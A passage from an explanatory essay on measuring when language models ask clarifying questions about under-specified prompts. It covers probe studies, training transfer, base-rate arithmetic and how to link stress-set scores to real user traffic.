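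The same control weakened another result. Without it, probes trained on SelfAware scored close to chance on SUM, which suggested that models represent questions nobody can answer separately from questions where the user has left out information. With the control, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The researchers treat it as unresolved whether models represent the two separately.

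#### From single questions to dialogue

The probes did much worse when information arrived over several turns. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information to answer. Probes trained on single questions had worked best in the middle and late layers, but on these conversations they scored only 0.20–0.55 in those layers for three of the four models tested. Scores well below 0.5 mean that the signal was sometimes reversed. In 74–98% of conversations, these probes indicated that the model had enough information before it did, typically one or two turns early.

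Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a rule based on how far the conversation had progressed did equally well, because later turns are more likely to be complete. When the researchers compared only turns at the same position, the probes averaged about 0.80 and the word-based classifier scored 0.79. In dialogue, then, the probes may still be detecting familiar wording rather than missing information. This weakens the case for extending results on single prompts to continuity instructions, which usually come after several turns.

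#### Using the signal to decide when to ask

Kamiński and colleagues also used the probes as gates. When a probe indicated that information was missing, the gate made the model decline to answer a single question or, in a conversation, ask for the missing information. On single questions, the gates raised the share of correct behaviour by 15 to 21 percentage points over the models' defaults, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary outperformed the gates by 5 to 9 points.

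In the conversations, a simulated user answered the model's questions. These are the shares of tasks that each model completed correctly:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Told to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Recap of everything the user said | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
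| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate given the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |

The probe gate never beat the recap, which just restates the user's messages before the final answer. Detection wasn't the main obstacle, since perfect labels would have added at most 8 points. Of the turns on which the gate asked, 74–88% were really incomplete, compared with 54–58% for a gate that asked at random.

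One reason is that answering too early did little harm. In one conversation, a user planned to sell 72 muffins at $2 each, and the model answered $144. When the user then mentioned that a quarter of the muffins were for charity, the model corrected the total to $108. A single-turn stress set would count the first answer as a failure, which it would have been if the user had stopped reading there.

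Probes can show that a model's activity contains information, but not that the model uses it. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) identifies a small number of neurons whose activity predicts whether a question is ambiguous. It reports that changing the activity of those neurons alone shifts models from answering confidently to abstaining, which is evidence that the neurons influence the models' behavior. But abstaining is different from asking for the missing information, and neurons that respond to vague phrasing could have the same effect.

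#### A parallel case with misleading wording

In *Structured but Silent*, a study of tool use, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or similar processing, and whether it asks for a change to something, such as a booking. The study shows what happens to these probes when a request's wording is misleading. It does not cover clarifying questions, so it is a parallel and not evidence about when models ask for clarification.

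The researchers wrote 220 deceptive queries. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the query contains the answer. The probes predicted all three labels correctly for 92.5–94.8% of ordinary queries but only 58–62% of deceptive ones. The accuracy of classifiers that saw only the text fell from 83–86% to 36–39%.

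So the probes depended partly on surface cues, but less than the text classifiers did. A model that asks for missing information could easily depend on such cues too, so a stress set should include prompts like the one about the "atached report". The deceptive queries may also be harder in other ways, so misleading wording may not explain the whole drop.

### Whether training to ask transfers

If training teaches a model to look for missing information, the model should also improve on kinds of gaps it wasn't trained on, and it should still answer when nothing is missing. The published results are much better on the first point than on the second.

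Ellinger and Groh tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies, one preferred and one not. Apart from a few general examples, every pair came from conversations that ended with "Why can it fly?" They then tested the model on other unclear references, such as "Why is it sweet?" after a mention of two sweet things. A reply counted as correct if it asked which thing was meant, hedged, or covered both. Tuning raised the share of correct replies from 13.5% to 96.4%, and 60% of all the tuned model's replies were clarifying questions.

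Tuning also changed how the model defined ambiguous words such as "bat". The share of replies that gave several meanings, or acknowledged that there was more than one, rose from 15% to 98% in French and from 7% to nearly 100% in Russian. In English it was already 97% before tuning. The effect therefore transferred from unclear references to unclear words, though a model could achieve this by listing meanings without ever asking which one the user meant.

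When the reference was clear, meaning only one thing in the conversation fitted the question, the tuned model shifted markedly towards asking and hedging in all five languages tested. The accuracy score did not show this because it counted every clarifying question as correct. Only nine of the preferred replies used in training came from conversations with a clear reference, so the model had few examples of when not to ask. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more. Their result is close to what the wording explanation predicts, since the model learned to be cautious about a form of question and became less consistent about checking whether the context already made the reference clear.

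Li and colleagues did train on clear questions. Their method, CIGAsk, gives the model a bonus for asking about questions labelled ambiguous and a penalty for asking about clear ones. On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones, a *d*′ of about 1.8. Without the bonus and penalty, the rates were 17.1% and 3.6%, a *d*′ of about 0.9. The labels therefore made the model both more willing to ask and better at choosing when to ask.

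A model rewarded for matching ambiguity labels can earn the reward by relying on wording that correlates with them. One question labeled ambiguous was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", shown above a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model could respond correctly without reading the table if it asked for clarification whenever a question didn't name a year. Showing the same question above a table with only one year would test for this, because the model should then answer without asking.

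Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, but for two of the three clarification datasets they mean that the same training method worked when they retrained the model on each one. The closest thing to a test of transfer is two sets of general knowledge questions that the model hadn't trained on. It asked about 5.6% and 9.4% of the items, so it hadn't learned to question everything. Some of its questions were sensible, such as which year a user meant by "this month". But the sets have no labels for ambiguity, so these rates can't show whether it asked about the right items.

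In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, a newer study, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) do report a hit rate on an unfamiliar dataset. They made vaguer versions of complete requests. For example, they reduced a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications to "Help me work on this article". After training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters asked questions in response to 88–91% of the vague requests and 5.2% of the complete ones. A system prompt that encouraged asking did far worse, leading to questions in response to 38–47% of the vague requests and 42.8% of the complete ones.

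The trained model's *d*′ on these requests is nearly 3, but the vague and complete versions are worded differently. The vaguest requests are usually only 5 to 10 tokens long, so a model could do well on them by asking a question whenever a request is short and has few details. A tester should run a classifier that sees only the message, especially on this set.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained models on AmbigQA, the source of Su and Cardie's questions, which they had not used in training. The Qwen model went from asking for clarification on 1.1% of ambiguous questions to 16.3%, and a Gemma model trained the same way went from 1.1% to 34.4%. The paper doesn't state the false-alarm rates, but its other figures imply that only about two thirds of the models' clarifying questions were about ambiguous items. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% of the items were ambiguous, so a model asking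 at random would have been right almost as often.

If that share holds for the whole dataset, the false-alarm rates were about 10% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma, which gives a *d*′ of only 0.2 to 0.3. The training mostly transferred a tendency to ask. Even models told to judge ambiguity have trouble matching AmbigQA's labels, so some of the fall in *d*′ from nearly 3 is due to the test rather than the training.

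### Results that would justify the claim

Suppose a tester adds three groups of 40 prompts to the 120 frames: complete prompts that look incomplete, long prompts that lack one fact, and the same long prompts with the fact supplied. Here is how often four invented models ask:

| Prompts | Model C | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, information missing | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
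| Frames, irrelevant text | 90% | 20% | 85% | 85% |
| Frames, information supplied | 85% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Complete but look incomplete | 85% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Long, one fact missing | 5% | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| Long, complete | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Model C asks for clarification almost as often when it has the information it needs as when it doesn't, so it is reacting to wording. Model D asks when a conversation opens with a short command, but usually doesn't ask if any text comes before the command, whether or not that text is relevant.

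Model E checks the context, and its results show that it can detect when a short request lacks its text, referent or earlier format. But it confidently gives the person painting the village hall a number of tins instead of asking for the missing information, so the results don't show that it can tell when to ask.

Model F's results would support the broader claim if it also meets two conditions. First, it has to ask about the information that is actually missing, which a model that asks the painter about colour has not done. Second, if its developers trained it on prompts like these, it has to show the same pattern on a prompt type they left out of training, with low false-alarm rates on that type's controls.

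A model could also fall between E and F. F's hit rate of 70% on 40 long prompts has a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. The whole interval is far above the 5% on the complete versions, but it is too wide to rank F against a model that scored 60%. Comparing models on this kind of gap requires more long prompts, and they should cover different kinds of missing fact, because forty prompts that all omit wall height would test only whether a model knows what information it needs to order paint.

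## What the scores say about natural traffic

A stress set usually contains a much larger share of incomplete prompts than natural traffic does, and this changes what its scores mean. Take a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and give it 1,000 prompts, half of which need a question:

- It asks about 80% of the 500 incomplete prompts, which makes 400 needed questions.
- It asks about 5% of the 500 complete prompts, which makes 25 unnecessary questions.
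- Of its 425 questions, 400 are needed, or 94%.

Now give the same model 1,000 prompts of which only 50 need a question:

- It asks about 80% of the 50 incomplete prompts, which makes 40 needed questions.
- It asks about 5% of the 950 complete prompts, which makes 47.5 unnecessary questions on average.
- Of its 87.5 questions, 40 are needed, or 46%.

If *b* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of questions that are needed is *bH*/[*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*]. Here is how it changes for this model:

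| Base rate | Needed questions per 1,000 prompts | Unnecessary questions | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

When the base rate is low, the share of questions that were needed depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which a small set measures only roughly. If the 5% false-alarm rate comes from 6 questions on 120 complete control prompts, its 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 10.5%. At a base rate of 5%, the share of needed questions could then be anywhere from 29% to 65%, even if the hit rate is exactly right. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about ordinary use therefore needs many more complete prompts than incomplete ones.

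The base rate can also change which model is better. Model A, from the earlier example, asks on 90% of incomplete prompts and 40% of complete ones, while model B asks on 70% and 12%. On a half-and-half set, A is the better choice if missing a gap is more than 1.4 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. At a base rate of 5%, A catches 10 more gaps than B per 1,000 prompts but asks 266 more unnecessary questions. A is then the better choice only if missing a gap is more than about 27 times as bad.

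In *PersonaCUABench*, where agents serve simulated users with fairly complete requests, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had already stated. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Not all of the 53% were mistakes, because some users had asked to review the agent's plan before it acted.

### Reweighting by prompt type

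The mix of prompt types can also differ between a stress set and traffic. Suppose a model scores 80% on a set with equal numbers of the three types. The last column of this table gives invented shares for the prompts that need a question in some body of traffic:

| Kind of gap | Hit rate on the set | Share in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-object command | 90% | 10% |
| Deictic reference | 80% | 20% |
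| Continuity instruction | 70% | 40% |
| Anything else | Not tested | 30% |

The three tested types contribute 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.53 to the overall hit rate. The model therefore asks about at least 53% of the incomplete prompts in this traffic, and up to 83% if it asks about all of the untested 30%. If the untested gaps are like the missing wall height in the paint order, and the model asks about only 10% of them, the overall rate is 56%. Dividing 0.53 by the 70% that the set covers gives 76%, which is close to the original score but leaves out the untested 30%.

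False-alarm rates need the same treatment. The controls in a stress set are short commands with their material supplied, whereas most complete prompts in traffic are ordinary questions and instructions. Suppose 5% of prompts in traffic are under-specified, and a model asks unnecessarily on 5% of the controls but on only 1% of ordinary complete prompts. It then asks 9.5 unnecessary questions per 1,000 prompts, not the 47.5 that the control rate implies, and the share of its questions that are needed is 81% instead of 46%. So a stress set can make a model look more intrusive than it is in traffic, as well as more careful.

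Reweighting corrects only the mix of prompt types. It still relies on the model responding to real prompts of each type as it does to those written for the stress set, which may not hold if the model reacts to familiar wording.

### What is known about real prompts

No published study seems to have measured how often prompts in natural traffic need a clarifying question under a rule that considers context and stakes, though some studies of real prompts measure related things. The 5% above is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher. Herlihy and colleagues used an automatic classifier, which marked more than 23% of their OpenAssistant queries as critically under-specified.

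Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, studied how people word requests for advice. They criticise earlier work on clarification because its prompts were "constructed rather than sampled", as the prompts in a stress set are too. They took their own prompts from three public logs. The largest is WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of OpenAI's models. A language model scored features of each opening prompt, such as how many separate wishes it contained and how specific they were. A clustering method then sorted the prompts into six groups. One group, 16% of the WildChat prompts in the study, consists mostly of long messages with little information about what the user wants.

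That figure is a share of 7,225 requests for advice, not a base rate for all prompts. Those requests make up only 0.6% of the 1.2 million English opening prompts that Baek and colleagues started with, so the group they identified is about one in 1,000 of those prompts. They also excluded instructions to write, translate or summarise, so the study provides almost no evidence about missing-object commands. Most importantly, nobody judged whether each prompt needed a clarifying question, which depends on whether the prompt contains the necessary information, not on how concisely or precisely it is written.

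The replies in the logs are more relevant to stress sets. Assistants asked for clarification on 8.1% of the long, uninformative prompts, hardly more than the 6.7% for a comparison group of average prompts. They asked on 11.9% of another group of prompts, which were short, openly vague and about the user's own situation. By Baek and colleagues' measure, these prompts were at least as under-specified as the long ones. The researchers conclude that whether an assistant asks depends on how the user presents the gap, not on how much is missing. The logs can't prove this, since the two groups may differ in other ways, and the models that wrote the replies are now old. But if it is right, a set of short, bare commands tests the gaps that models are most likely to ask about, and its hit rate will overstate how often they ask about gaps in longer messages.

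*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among opening prompts that requested a task, the share that explicitly named the action fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. These shares are based on 296 and 251 prompts, so the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from about 4 to 20 percentage points.

In that study, a prompt counts as explicit if it names the action, even if it leaves out other necessary information. "Summarise." with no text would be explicit, while a pasted essay with no instruction would be implicit. The trend therefore doesn't show that more prompts need a clarifying question. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users now leave more unsaid because they expect the model to infer it, which it often can. The change could also come from new users with different habits, since ChatGPT's audience grew enormously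 between the two samples.

The three prompt types don't cover messages that consist of material with no instruction, which rose from 3.9% of requests in 2023 to 7.6% in 2025 in the same data. In these messages the user supplies the object and leaves out the verb, which is the reverse of a missing-object command. Someone who pastes in 40 lines of code may want the model to explain, fix or extend it. Some of these messages came later in a conversation, where an earlier turn may have supplied the instruction.

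#### Benchmarks made from real prompts

A benchmark of real prompts is unrepresentative if the prompts were selected for difficulty. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, built RIFTS from 1,740 opening prompts in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening prompt alone, what the user would do after the reply: correct or rephrase the request, seek clarification, ask a follow-up question, or none of these. For each outcome, they took the prompts the model had predicted correctly and kept those with the highest predicted likelihood. In the benchmark, the correct response is a question for every outcome except the last.

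The models tested on RIFTS, all of them now old, behaved as expected on 96% of the prompts that called for no question but on only 2% of the others. RIFTS can't provide a base rate, because it has roughly equal numbers of prompts for each outcome. It also consists of extreme cases chosen by a weak predictor, which scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Some of its labels would fail the labelling rule for stress sets. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labelled as needing clarification, but a model can list the common causes without asking. Other items clearly need a question, such as snippets of code with no instruction.

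Shaikh and colleagues also analysed ordinary conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. The assistants' rate isn't obviously too low, since people playing the assistant in a set of booking conversations also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. But those people also asked follow-up questions for more details, which the study counts separately and which the chatbots rarely asked. Users of the chatbots corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, but a correction can follow a bad answer to a complete prompt, so this doesn't measure how often prompts are under-specified either.

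Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, measured how much unstated information lowers the quality of answers. They collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. A language model rewrote each question to spell out what the user had left implicit, and people checked the result. "How do I remove this?", for example, became a question about the metal fitting left behind by a ceiling hook. Scores rose for all six models that answered both versions, including these three:

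| Model | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

These gains don't show how often the models should have asked. In most of the examples, "this" refers to something in the attached picture, so the question is complete for anyone who recognises what the picture shows. Some rewrites do part of the recognising for the model, such as one that names the video game in a screenshot. The benchmark also scores only the content of the answer, so a model that replied with a sensible clarifying question would have scored close to zero. Several filters reduced the original 86,052 questions to 653, and one of them removed questions that older models answered well.

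### The same words in a conversation

People usually send "Continue." after something they want continued, so it is nearly always complete in use, though it is nearly always incomplete in a stress set. Šekrst and Karlić give "Continue" and "Do the same for the rest" as examples of messages that rely on earlier turns. More than half of the prompts in each of their two samples came from later in a conversation.

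Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, estimated how many later messages depend on earlier ones. They took 350 real conversations with 5 to 10 exchanges each, and had GPT-5 classify every user message after the first:

| Kind of message | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New request that stands alone | "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?" | 36.4% |
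| Follow-up with concrete feedback | "Can the opening be a bit more inviting?" | 30.5% |
| Follow-up without concrete feedback | "And does George like it too?" | 33.1% |

Almost 64% of these messages refer to something earlier, so many of them would look under-specified in an empty chat, but the conversation usually supplies the missing information. When the researchers deleted the whole history, reply quality clearly fell. When they kept only the last exchange, three of the four models did about as well as with the full conversation, so the missing information is usually in that exchange.

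This greatly affects the base rate for a particular wording. If an assistant with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate receives "Continue." 1,000 times, and in 20 of those cases there is nothing to continue, it will ask 18 needed questions and 49 unnecessary ones. For this wording, scores on the supplied version of a frame reflect users' experience better than scores on the incomplete version, although testers tend to be more interested in the incomplete version.

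The share of dependent messages varies with the conversations in the sample. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat without restricting the sample to long conversations. About 55% of the messages after the first were new requests, compared with 36.4% in the longer conversations. The categories also differ, because Jin and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as new. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages tried to get a better result by adding feedback or detail. Users evidently repair many unsatisfactory replies themselves, so a wrong guess in a chat often adds a turn rather than ruining the whole task.

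### Whose prompts the logs contain

A base rate from one log may not hold for another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. By the end of the period studied, 55% of WildChat conversations were requests to generate text, compared with 12% of Copilot conversations. Simple factual queries made up 17% of WildChat and 49% of Copilot. Users leave out different details when they request a cover letter than when they ask about a capital city, so the two logs would almost certainly have different base rates.

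Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active ones, and they warn against treating the dataset as typical. WildChat's later months also contain huge numbers of prompts that share identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and software probably generated them. A random sample from those months could include the same template hundreds of times. Copilot's users aren't typical of everyone either, since the product grew out of a search engine and its data are two years old.

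People also use different sites for different purposes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a site where visitors compare models, are shorter than those in WildChat and contain more unusual and ill-defined tasks. Someone testing a chatbot might send "Fix this." just to see what happens. Baek and colleagues' results fit this description. Their short, openly vague group made up 21% of advice requests in LMSYS and 14% in WildChat, while their long, uninformative group made up 8% in LMSYS and 16% in WildChat.

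The 2023 and 2025 prompts that Šekrst and Karlić compared come from *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that users chose to publish. According to its documentation, people probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. Users have little reason to publish a chat in which they forgot an attachment and the model asked for it, so the dataset probably contains too few of the cases that a stress set covers.

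### Users who don't answer

A question doesn't help a user who leaves without answering it. No published figure seems to exist for how often this happens, but the rate would affect when a model should ask. In the earlier example of writing a draft, asking was better than guessing when the guess had less than a 58% chance of being right. If 30% of users left without answering and so got nothing, that threshold would fall to 33%. For deleting a file, where a wrong guess is much more harmful, it would fall only from 95% to 92%.

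A company could use its own logs to estimate the share of users who leave. It would compare how often conversations end right after a clarifying question with how often they end when the model has asked nothing and the task is clearly unfinished. Clarifying questions can also affect what people do with the answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study with human participants, reports that the questions affected how people engaged with the answer and also improved it.

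Simulated users are a poor guide to such behaviour. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, took the goals of real WildChat users and gave them to 24 language models that played the user. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and supplied background. A clustering method sorted these descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compared how real and simulated users were spread across the groups, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

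| Comparison | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Real users with the closest simulator | 0.246 | 0.411 |

The closest simulators were Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding and UserLM-8b for writing, though UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which may have improved its result. Gemini produced too few terse, businesslike messages and too many greetings and thanks in the coding conversations. Terse messages seem especially likely to leave something out, so simulated traffic could make under-specified prompts look rarer than they are. But the simulators imitated how users make requests and give context better than they imitated style, so the error may be smaller than the overall figures suggest.

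Simulated users can also answer questions badly. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents that received a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, while the others scored 0.29. Real users can change their minds too, but when a simulated user does, the benchmark has no fixed task to score against.

### Linking a stress set to traffic

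*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI that a tester could adapt. The researchers randomly sampled user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and kept everything that came before each message. An unreleased OpenAI model then wrote the next reply. The researchers used the share of replies that broke a given rule as a forecast, which they checked against real conversations after the model's release.

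The study compared these forecasts with ones based on real prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had responded to them badly. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time. Forecasts from the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. A stress set concentrates difficult prompts in much the same way, which is a reason not to infer trends in traffic from its scores. The evidence is indirect, because the study didn't measure clarifying questions.

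In the test on GPT-5.4, random sampling underestimated the rate of one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21, mainly because the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the conditions of the live product. Its predictions for the 20 categories in that test were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

Adapted to clarifying questions, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Sample user messages with their full context.** The sample should include later turns as well as opening prompts. The tester needs the system prompt, earlier turns, stored memory, files and attachments. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with attachments, which here would remove many complete requests such as "Summarise this." A log that keeps the message but loses the file is worse, because it makes every such request look incomplete. The tester should also remove repeated templates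 and limit the number of messages from any one user.
2. **Label the messages by the rule used for the stress set.** Two people should do this without seeing the logged reply or anything after it. Small errors matter when gaps are rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages need a question and the annotators wrongly add 2% of the other 950, the apparent base rate rises from 5% to 6.9%.
3. **Estimate the base rate and the share of each type.** If 50 of 1,000 messages need a question, the 95% interval for the base rate is 3.8% to 6.5%. The shares are much less certain. If 5 of those 50 are missing-object commands, the interval for that share runs from about 4% to 21%.
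4. **Run the same models on the set and on the sample.** The tester compares the hit and false-alarm rates, and checks whether the models come out in the same order. This needs more than a few models, because three models would come out in the same order by chance one time in six, and five models one time in 120.
5. **Report the gaps that the set doesn't cover.** These might include material with no instruction, long messages that lack one fact, and requests with an unstated scope. If a kind of gap is common in the sample, the author can write new frames for it.
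6. **Repeat the check after release and whenever the product changes.** If a chat app adds memory, for example, many requests for the "same format as last time" become complete overnight.

Labelling enough messages for the third step takes a lot of work, but a quick automatic filter can reduce it. For example, the filter might flag 2,000 of 20,000 messages as possibly incomplete. The annotators label 500 of the flagged messages and find that 40% need a question, which suggests about 800 of the 2,000 do. They also label 1,000 of the 18,000 unflagged messages and find that 1% need one, which suggests another 180. The estimated base rate is then 980 out of 20,000, or 4.9%. Labelling only flagged messages would have given 4.0%, because it would have missed the messages that need a question but that the filter didn't flag.

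Vague requests need care during labelling because some users are vague on purpose. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, identifies a group of "vague requesters" who leave out details and let the agent decide. If someone writes "make the page look nicer" because they want the agent to choose, the agent doesn't need to ask a question. Annotators can often recognise this from earlier turns, which is another reason to sample whole sessions.

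Researchers outside the large companies can do much of this with public data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of OpenAI's own logs, the forecasts were weaker but still informative. Researchers can't get the base rate for a particular product from a public log, but they can use one to check whether a set omits common kinds of gap and whether models rank differently on real prompts than on the set.

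### Scores without a traffic sample

A tester who skips this procedure can still make claims about the prompts in the set and others like them, such as that a model asks for the missing text after 90% of short commands, that it does so more reliably than another model, or that a new system prompt raised the false-alarm rate on the controls. But the scores can't show how many users will receive a summary of an invented report, how many will have to answer unnecessary questions, or which model would serve users better.

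The tester can also give a range that depends on stated assumptions. If between 2% and 10% of real prompts need a question, and the model at the start of this calculation treats real prompts as it treated those in the set, between 25% and 64% of its questions would be needed. A company that knows its own traffic can substitute its own base rate, as long as the tester has published the hit and false-alarm rates for each prompt type.
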